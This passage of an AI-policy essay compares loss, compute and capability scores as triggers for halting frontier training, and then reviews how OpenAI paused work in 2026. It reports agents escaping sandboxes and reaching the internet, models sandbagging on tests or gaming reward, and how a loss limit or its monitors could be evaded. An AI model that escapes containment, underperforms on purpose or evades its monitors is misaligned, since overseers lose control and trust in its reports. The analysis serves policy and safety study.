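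In a triggered halt, the limit could be the loss A's model had when it failed the test, and B would stop once its own loss fell to about that level. B's efficient method would not let it get around the limit, because a run that gets the same result from half the operations has the same loss. For pretraining, loss serves the same purpose as effective compute, and nobody has to estimate how efficient a method is.

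It is difficult to decide how close two models must be to count as similar, because a fixed margin in loss covers less time when loss falls faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published values. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A rule that treated any model within 0.02 of A's loss as similar would have covered models up to about eleven months behind A at the old rate, but it covers less than seven weeks at the new one. Drafters would therefore have to revise the margin along with the limit. The new rate is uncertain because, as OpenAI admits, there are few test data. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the change in slope is a measurement artefact,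 though Mowshowitz himself doubts it.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan argued against a limit based on loss alone by comparing OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5. OpenAI's o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

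GPT-4.5 causes a worse problem for a loss limit. Its loss is about 0.876, lower than o3's, but it scores 137, 12 points below o3. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates a model's minimum capability but not its maximum, since reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability without changing the loss.

Extending the halt to lineages would solve part of this problem. The nearly identical losses suggest that OpenAI built GPT-4o, o1 and o3 on the same base model or on close relatives. If it did, a halt on o3's lineage would probably have stopped work on the other two without anyone measuring their loss. But another developer with a base model at 0.90 could have applied similar reinforcement learning and produced something like o3, and a loss limit of 0.89 would not have covered it.

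Pachocki and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much loss should count, since Pachocki never proposed a limit based on loss alone. If later training only draws out abilities a model gained in pretraining, as Pachocki holds, GPT-4.5 might have had more ability left to draw out than its score showed, which would be a reason to stop it first. Loss may also matter for oversight. Kaplan accepts that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to, according to IT之家. He still thinks developers can track specific misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if they strengthen the monitoring models as the monitored ones grow.

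Kaplan also worries that under a loss limit, developers who could not improve their base models might do more reinforcement learning on smaller ones. A badly designed reward can teach an agent to chase the score or pursue the wrong aim. As evidence, he cites automated misalignment scores from Anthropic's own tests, which fall as the pretrained model gets larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak because there are only four models and they presumably differ in more than size. Kaplan also cautions that models have become more aware of being tested, which complicates the comparison.

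### Comparing loss across developers

Kaplan's chart puts Anthropic's curve next to OpenAI's, but readers can compare only the shapes, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, which depend on how it splits text into tokens. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic would reach a limit on loss per token too early.

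Suppose that model B's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and model C's splits it into 320. B's loss is 0.80 per token and C's is 0.65, but B predicts the whole passage slightly better, with a total loss of 250 × 0.80 = 200 against 320 × 0.65 = 208 for C. Dividing each total by the number of bytes and by ln 2 gives a fair comparison of 0.289 bits per byte for B and 0.300 for C. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte for this reason. Microsoft itself did not need the conversion, because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

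Those test data come from OpenAI's own codebase, which makes them an odd choice for a shared standard. A developer whose model had seen less code would appear further from the limit than it was. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a common dataset. The third party would have to keep it secret. Under a loss limit, unlike on most tests, developers gain by doing badly, and a developer that knew the text could train its model to do badly on that text alone.

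*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower loss is not always the more accurate one, even on the same dataset. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gives the correct answer a probability of 55% every time, so it is right on all ten, and its loss is 0.60. The other gives the correct answer a probability of 90% on nine questions and 1% on the last. It gets one wrong, but its loss is 0.56 because its confidence on the other nine outweighs the mistake. Small differences in loss between B and A are therefore weak evidence about which model is more capable.

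### Gaming a loss limit

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how a developer could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a token that does occur, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that at once, but a subtler version might work. If a model with a loss of 0.70 learns to give one token in a hundred a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.5, its loss rises by 0.01 × ln(5,000), or about 0.085. The loss is now 0.785, above a limit of 0.75, so the model passes with little harm to the abilities its developer cares about.

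To detect anything a developer has hidden, Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps to train the model a little further to recover it. They accept that some cases would be ambiguous, because a company might change its tokenizer, or train its model to predict several tokens at once or fill in missing ones, for ordinary research reasons. Kaplan thinks loss would become easier to manipulate once a limit depended on it, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable when people have a reason to target it. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotaging loss on a known dataset would be trivial but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game.

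Larsen and colleagues would support a loss limit even as it stands, provided a third party judged compliance, but they prefer other ways of slowing AI development. One reason is that base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could probably build still smarter ones while its developer stayed within the limit. Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep finding better pretraining methods that they cannot yet use, and would restrict that research too.

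### Scores on capability tests

Kaplan would base part of a pacing regime on a score measured after post-training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such a score includes gains from reinforcement learning and from copying another model's answers, and developers can compare scores without using the same tokenizer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart but have similar losses on Pachocki's chart, so a rule based on loss would have treated them as nearly the same model.

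The index has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. The spacing depends on the statistical model behind the index. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* gives frontier progress as about 0.6 units a year, while the table that shows the acceleration puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, evidently on another scale. A threshold such as "within five points of A" would therefore need a new justification each time A's score rose or Epoch revised the index.

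The scores are also imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If A scored 154 and the rule covered every model within three points, measurement error alone could determine whether B stopped.

An average over many tests can also hide the ability that matters for a trigger. GPT-4.5 scores four points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet on Anthropic's version of the index, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 the worse of the two at coding. If he is right, the general score would misrank the two models for a trigger based on coding ability. A score also cannot include an ability that nobody has thought to test, which was Pachocki's reason for preferring loss. He adds that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 era were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, so administrators would have to keep replacing the tests behind a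 score limit.

A developer could game the score by keeping it low. It could postpone post-training until the halt ended, make little effort to show testers what the model could do, or divide its work among several specialised models, each with a modest average score. The model might also hold back, since Pachocki expects models to become more aware that they are being tested.

### Drawing one boundary three ways

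Suppose that A's day-60 checkpoint fails its test and that the rule stops similar runs elsewhere. Besides B and C there are two new developers. E has downloaded a base model that took 10^26 FLOP to train and spent 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. F is training a large model with older methods that are half as efficient as A's. The administrators have measured everyone's loss in the same units. A run counts as similar if it meets the line for the chosen measure:

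- on compute, a planned total of at least half of A's, or 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP;
- on loss, a figure no more than 0.02 above A's, or 0.76 at most;
- on score, a figure no more than five points below A's, or at least 155.

| Developer | Planned compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score | Under the compute line | Under the loss line | Under the score line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 10^26 | 0.74 | 160 | Stops | Stops | Stops |
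| B | 4 × 10^26 | 0.75 | 157 | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| C | 8 × 10^26 | 0.73 | 148 | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| E | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.82 | 159 | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| F | 6 × 10^26 | 0.84 | 145 | Stops | Continues | Continues |

The figures are invented, but the differences follow the published data. E resembles o3, with an unremarkable base model and strong post-training. C resembles GPT-4.5, with an excellent base model and a modest score. The halt covers every developer shown except A under some measures but not others. D does not appear because its product belongs to A's lineage, so a halt that covers lineages stops it under every measure.

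The compute line gives the worst result. B and E continue although their models score closest to A's, and F stops because its methods are inefficient. Adjusting for efficiency helps, because B's run is equivalent to 8 × 10^26 FLOP with A's methods and F's to only 3 × 10^26. B would then stop and F would continue, as under the loss line, but the adjustment would not stop E.

Which line works better, loss or score, depends on where the capability came from. If A's model learned it during months of practice on hacking exercises, the score line is more useful, because E may have done the same practice and C has not. If it came from pretraining, the loss line is more useful, because C's model probably has the capability too and post-training would bring it out. Testers may not know on day 60 which explanation is right.

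### What a combined test would look like

Counting how many of the three thresholds a run meets works badly as a way to combine the measures. If a run had to meet all three, only A would stop. If one were enough, everyone would stop, including F. If two were required, A, B and C would stop but E would continue, though E's model scores one point below A's.

It makes more sense to use the measures at different stages. Compute can determine who has to report and hand over a model for measurement. Reporting is a small burden, so the compute line can be low, but a second line for post-training is needed to cover developers like E. E's 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning is 200 times the institute's limit of 10^23, which would serve here as a reporting line instead of a ban. Developers whose models then met either the loss line or the score line, in this case B, C and E, would stop provisionally.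 F would continue once the administrators had its figures.

The stop would last until testers had checked C's model for the named capability itself. They would first have to post-train the model to some extent, since a base model might fail the test because it lacked that training.

A developer would find it harder to cheat on both loss and score. If B trained its model to do badly on rare tokens, its loss would rise, but its score would still be above the threshold. If C put off post-training to keep its score low, its loss would still be low enough to stop it. E could still escape by doing badly on the capability tests, since its loss is already too high to stop it. To check such cases, the administrators would need people inside the company. Kaplan proposes embedding outside auditors to verify the figures for models that outsiders cannot use.

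Kaplan's regime also tests whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it and measures how far AI is speeding up AI research. Both measure danger directly, not whether B resembles A, so a drafter could make them separate triggers. B's own results could then stop its training even if A had never failed a test.

C is the hardest case for the combined test, because loss alone would stop it. Kaplan would presumably object that C scores 12 points below A. But the score is low because C has hardly begun post-training, and nobody yet knows what the model can do. That uncertainty is a good reason to hold C for the weeks that testing takes, but not for longer if the tests find nothing.

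## Deciding which activities stop

If administrators order developer C to halt for a few weeks while testers examine its model, C still has its chips, its researchers and the models it finished earlier. How much the halt achieves depends on what C may do with them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restricting training and restricting inference, which means running a finished model, as separate powers that a government might need, and adds that limits on algorithmic research may also become necessary. Drafters therefore have to decide on each activity separately. Delaying only pretraining may gain very little time.

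### Training

Pretraining is the easiest activity to stop, because a run like A's occupies about 100,000 chips for three months and is hard to hide. A would lose little revenue at first, since it could turn the chips over to customers. But A could build a much stronger model from its existing base model, as OpenAI apparently did with o3.

Stopping large-scale reinforcement learning closes that route, and matters most when the trigger is a skill that models acquire through practice, such as hacking. It also has a greater downside, because developers use this stage to correct misbehaviour and to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. A complete ban would leave known faults in models that customers are using. It would also be harder to enforce, because much of the computation goes into running the model while it attempts tasks, which can look like serving customers from outside the company.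 *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) classes this computation as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could probably verify limits on post-training if they had physical access to the company and could read its code, worklogs and records of chip use.

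Fine-tuning adds a small amount of training to a finished model, often to fit it to one customer's documents. Banning it everywhere would hurt ordinary businesses and prevent little harm, except where somebody fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards or strengthen the capability that triggered the halt. A rule could forbid fine-tuning within the model lineage that met the trigger and allow it elsewhere.

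Training on another model's outputs mostly helps developers who are behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow so closely. Besides copying answers, they adopt efficiency methods that American companies have already proved and train on the same practice environments at lower cost. A ban on copying would therefore slow C by less than the difference between those two gaps, and only C's government could enforce it. A halt that keeps A from releasing anything stronger would have some of the same effect without C's consent, because C would have nothing new to copy.

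### Research and ordinary use

Researchers test new ideas on small models before spending months on a large run. If these experiments continue during a halt, the first large run afterwards starts with better methods. Suppose again that methods become three times as efficient each year. After a six-month halt, a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP would match a run of about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP using the old methods, so A would restart well ahead of where it stopped.

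It is uncertain how much cutting experiments would slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task AI can complete, measured in human working time. Banning all experiments would also stop most safety research, which uses the same chips and often the same methods. Nobody could enforce such a ban on a person training a small model on a single computer.

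Developers increasingly use finished models to write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. METR investigated this inside Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the pace has doubled and more than half of the extra speed comes from AI, removing AI from the research would slow Anthropic to less than 1.5 times its old pace. The range is wide, though, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Enforcing a halt on this use would require auditors to decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think auditors could manage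 this after some trial and error.

Ordinary use by customers can nearly always continue. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people would still have ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they are. Stopping use would hurt far more people than stopping training, and would be justified only if the danger came from a model already on the market. But if the rule bars a company's staff from using its newest model for AI research while letting customers use it freely, a competitor can buy access and do the same research.

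The simplest strict halt stops everything except customer use. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could order developers to spend all their compute on serving customers, so that auditors would not have to distinguish permitted experiments from forbidden ones. They regard this as a stopgap. It would also halt safety research.

### Runs already under way

On day 60, A's run is two-thirds finished. The rule could make A abort it, freeze it, or let it finish.

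If A aborts the run and deletes its checkpoints, it loses everything it has spent on them. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 60 days × $2 = $288 million.

If a company must delete its model when it finds the triggering capability, it has a strong reason not to look hard for that capability. Deletion also destroys the model that testers need to examine. Aborting a run this way makes sense mainly when the developer cannot protect the weights from theft.

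A freeze saves the checkpoint, together with the other data that the training program needs to resume, and releases the chips for other work. A loses time but little else. Developers usually shrink the adjustments to the weights gradually towards the end of a run, which noticeably improves the model. If A may "wind down" the run in this way over a few days, it will have a usable model trained on 6 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^26. With training compute growing fourfold a year, that shortfall equals only about three and a half months of growth. The definition of a freeze should therefore forbid winding down and post-training, apart from whatever testers need.

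Letting the run finish disrupts A least. It may be reasonable if the trigger sits far below the dangerous level and the run has a few days left, but here A would put another 3 × 10^26 FLOP into a model that has already met the trigger. The exemption would also encourage developers to start runs early. If B saw A getting close to the trigger, it could launch a year-long run just to have it covered. Reinforcement learning may have no fixed end, since a developer can continue for as long as the scores keep rising, so the rule would have to set an end date.

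A freeze is clearly the right choice for B and C, which stop only until testers have checked their models. Both may be allowed to resume within weeks.

### How much delay each kind of stop buys

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long some of these stops would delay two milestones: AI that matches the best humans at AI research and fully automates it, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. In its model, compute and the labour of human and AI researchers produce better algorithms, which lead to more capable AI, which then speeds up the research. Lifland published the results on 1 December 2026.

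| Restriction | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model may be used for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to one pretraining run while research continues. A delay of this kind postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

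When one run is delayed by six weeks, researchers still have their existing models and can use the chips for experiments. The run then starts with better methods, so the company makes up nearly all of the lost time. A waiting period, by contrast, slows the research itself each time a better model arrives.

A calculation much simpler than the group's model shows the effect. Suppose that each new model makes research r times as fast as the previous one did, and that researchers must wait W days before using it. In those W days they do work that the new model would have let them finish in W ÷ r days, so

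delay per new model = W × (1 − 1/r).

If r is 1.5, a 60-day wait adds 20 days of delay per model, or 60 days over three successive models. A 14-day wait adds 14 days over the same three models. Automating white-collar work takes longer than automating AI research, so more new models arrive along the way and the total delay is larger. If AI does not speed up research, r is 1 and the wait adds no delay. Lifland and colleagues make the same point about their own proposal, arguing that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to object, since they would expect the rule to have little effect.

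The main reason to be careful with the figures is that they depend on how much AI labour contributes to research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a model in which experiment compute is the only research input, so a waiting period would have no effect and a cut in compute would have a large one. METR's findings at Anthropic favour the AI Futures Project's assumption that AI labour matters, but they do not establish how much. Lifland describes the results for the 60- to 90-day wait as medians of wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

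Chips keep arriving while training is stopped, which also complicates longer halts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses at one capability level and then catches up with the extra compute. It measures exposure, the risk of catastrophe added up over time. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 of exposure during the wait, because the developer's current model is not very dangerous yet, and saves 0.201 afterwards. A pause that starts after about month 12.8 increases total exposure. These results assume that the risk of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If rapid progress is disproportionately dangerous, catching up quickly after a pause could make matters worse. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if an international agreement collapsed, a great deal of unused compute could be ready for a very fast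 takeoff.

### Waiting periods

The waits in the table come from the fourth of Amodei's principles for legislation, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process of using AI models to build better ones. This ranges from routine work, such as having a model write code that filters data, to a model building its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement. To draw a line between these, Amodei proposes that a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" be barred from helping to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days, and that a qualified agency be able to extend the wait substantially. The rule is a small triggered halt, because the arrival of a better model triggers it and only one activity stops.

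Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. According to a news story reposted as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it covers any newly trained model that advances the frontier but exempts safety work. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one, and keeps that loop from speeding up out of control.

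The exemption follows from that purpose, since nobody can study a model without using it. It is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, or building a tool that catches its coding mistakes, makes it both safer and better at AI research. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would give up the exemptions if companies learned to exploit them. They also suggest limiting safety research to a set share of compute and making companies publish the results, so that a company that did capabilities research there would be paying for work that all its competitors could use.

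Amodei's wording leaves a second gap, because a developer could improve its model in many small steps and claim that none was "significantly" better than the last. The modelled delays assume that no step escapes the rule. A drafter could avoid disputes over that word by using dates instead. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They say this lag would also postpone when a model could sabotage AI research or make its successor loyal to itself, and that the public would probably get to use a model before it started doing its developer's research.

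Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, sees the regulator as the weak point of the plan, according to Freedom Bunker. He complains that the essay discusses at length how to make AI behave well but never addresses how to do the same for the officials who could stop it. He also thinks that rules aimed only at the largest companies would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. A halt that lasts a fixed number of days gives officials little power to abuse, but his criticism applies to the power to extend it.

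### Capping research compute

The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but also wants to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for research that does not advance capabilities. Their proposal would cut capabilities research to about 19% and raise the share for serving customers to 51% and for the other research to 11%.

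To check this, the company would log every job on its chips, classify each one, convert different chips to a common unit and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Any job that improves capabilities counts towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. Larsen and Dean admit there are many edge cases and say they are not very confident in any particular detail. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. That is much longer than any delay in the table, although the milestone is different and the cap would interfere far more with a company's work.

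Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes the group's case against the alternative of blocking individual models. Under this approach, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if it fails to. Westover has two main objections.

- Releasing a dangerous model is not the only way to cause harm. Thieves could steal an algorithm from a company that never deployed the model it was meant for. Blocking models may also come too late, because stopping could take longer than expected, like braking only when the car is close to a cliff.
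- Nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and a company could end up carrying on as before with an official stamp.

He adds that a rival government would find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now makes a visible sacrifice. For now, he would ban the use of models less than six months old, or of any model made after January 2026, for AI research. Alternatively, he would cap research compute at zero or at 10% of what companies were spending at the end of 2026.

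Much of this applies to triggered halts in general, since they too wait for a finding about a model. Mowshowitz has a related worry about Amodei's risk assessments, which he thinks a company could easily game. But a cap has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't respond to findings. If a company catches its model trying to corrupt its successor, it needs to withdraw that model, and a cap doesn't require that. Lifland and other colleagues of Westover's wrote in August that a constant cap gains most of its time at fairly low capability levels, whereas time is most valuable later, when the risks are higher and AI can help more with safety research. They thought well-run risk assessment would be the better system, but much harder to build and easier for a government to use to punish a company it disliked.

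Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers to block the internal use of new models, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessment. Lifland and Dean (2026) replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, which compares caps on AI R&D compute with waiting periods and freezes, leaving risk assessment aside. They found caps about as good or slightly better, but said they might well change their minds. Ignoring politics, they would use both caps and waiting periods, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect over the longer term.

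Others doubt that the government should do any of this yet. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would move resources away from the riskiest research only after automated research had passed a stated threshold, and are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harm. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position. He thinks governments will probably try to slow AI eventually, and wants better mechanisms ready by then because the existing ones are flawed. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) argues that nobody can time an absolute pause precisely, and recommends a slowdown whose strength can be adjusted. It proposes a hard cap on research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a limit on single training runs as a backstop.

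A cap and a trigger can work together. If a 15% cap is already in force when testers find the capability in A's checkpoint, the administrators can cut A's share to zero the same day, and the auditors already have the logs they need to check that A complies. Without a cap, they would have to set up the administration and auditing during the emergency.

### The hardwired pause

The measures described so far rely on monitoring how developers use their chips. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed changing the chips instead. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday describe this "hardwired pause" in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*. Manufacturers would switch from AI chips that can train frontier models to chips that can only run models, possibly only approved models. As the new chips became plentiful, governments would phase out the older ones.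 People could keep using existing AI, and researchers could use training chips for declared work at internationally governed sites.

Holliday told Nautilus that training needs certain operations that an inference-only chip would restrict. The most extreme version of such a chip has one model's weights built into its circuitry. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an example, the HC1 from the Toronto company Taalas. It runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had independently tested the claim when the article appeared.

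The plan is plausible because few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Production at so few companies could feasibly be stopped if a government were willing to do it. A hardwired pause would also partly solve the problem of chips piling up during a halt, because the new chips would be useless for training.

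According to *The Closing Window* (2026), chips that owners have already bought and moved are considerably harder to track than new production. Fithian expects purchase and tax records to reveal most of them, and says that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, which would be very hard to disguise. That protection weakens as methods improve, because at a threefold efficiency gain each year, the same training would need only about 400 chips after five years. The pause would slow such gains by making experiments harder, but Eichengreen and colleagues accept that the pause's length depends on those gains, and that it may not hold without a thorough census of existing chips. The tools for checking that older chips are not training anything are also unfinished.

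The plan assumes that both the United States and China want to pause and can verify that the other is pausing. Fithian thinks that other countries could slow down a superpower that refused, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than agreeing on one. An older essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, warned that a halt could drive research underground and into countries with looser rules. Eichengreen and colleagues also acknowledge that the companies whose models won approval might become privileged monopolies unless regulators restrained them, and that political leaders might lose patience long before the ten years were over.

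As ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* points out, nobody can correct or replace a model built into a chip without making a new chip. If users found a way around an approved model's safeguards, the flaw would remain in every chip already sold, although outside filters might catch some of the abuse. Chips that load approved models from memory would avoid this problem, but their makers would have to prevent owners from loading anything else. Built-in weights do not rule out all further training, because the HC1 has memory for small add-ons that fine-tune its model.

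A hardwired pause is too slow to respond to a trigger on day 60, because companies need time to design and manufacture the new chips. Until the new chips arrived, A, B and C would still have all their training chips, and the administrators would have to stop the three companies through inspections and compute audits.

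## What developers' own halts in 2026 stopped and left running

No administrator has yet had to stop A, B and C, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed parts of their own work several times. Each company chose the timing, scope and length of its halts, so they show what developers will accept voluntarily.

### OpenAI in July and August

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI first paused inference by frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. The company restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. It gave no dates. Reinforcement learning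 often involves running code, so the pause probably interrupted some training too.

The second stop applied only to OpenAI's Astra, which was then unreleased. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). The new controls required stronger sandboxes for any workload that ran model-written code, and network barriers that would hold even if an agent compromised one workload. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra that involved tools. Work that met the controls continued, but on 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to compliant environments, with safety and alignment work moving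 first. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after the stop, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*.

This stop comes closest to a triggered halt, because OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance. But the company's response was narrower than its mid-2024 policy implied. The policy ruled out further development of a model at that level, while OpenAI kept developing a model that might be Critical and stopped only the work that fell short of its security standard. If developer A did the same on day 60, it could move its run to a better-isolated cluster and continue training.

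OpenAI's August post also disclosed two stops to reinforcement learning. OpenAI paused training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and used the time to attack and harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also put its largest planned frontier run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, and customers could still use the models OpenAI had already released. OpenAI did not mention pretraining in the post, so a new base model could have been in training throughout.

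The two-week pause seems to have ended before OpenAI announced it, and the company did not give its start or end date. The large run had to wait until smaller experiments had produced more evidence of alignment, but OpenAI did not specify how much would be enough. It let the run go ahead on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

Since August, OpenAI has also had a triggered halt for individual runs. Classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations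 with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. OpenAI did not promise to stop by default when unsure in its larger halts.

OpenAI also halted internal deployment of a new model after a series of incidents, according to its post on the safety of long-running models, but it did not announce any stop to the model's training. It turned the failures into adversarial tests and rebuilt its monitoring to follow a model's whole sequence of actions. This kind of halt protects the company's own systems from the model, but it does not prevent the next model from being stronger.

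### OpenAI's 11 days in September

On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (quoted in Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The company said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

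OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Pretraining may never have stopped, though the company's wording is unclear. The phrase "with tool-use" in its September statement may limit all three activities listed there, which would exclude pretraining because it does not involve tools. OpenAI also later listed only reinforcement learning and inference as resuming.

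OpenAI also kept its strongest models running during its pause. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, describes how the company used them as agents to attack the barriers around its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in how OpenAI had set up its own services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it restarted training. In effect, the pause exempted agents that were trying to break out, because OpenAI needed their results to judge whether its repairs were good enough.

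OpenAI kept one restriction after the pause. It now trains frontier models without internet access and gives them a stored collection of web pages instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It will do this until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it did not say what those improvements would be.

### Anthropic's summer halt and its pretraining delay

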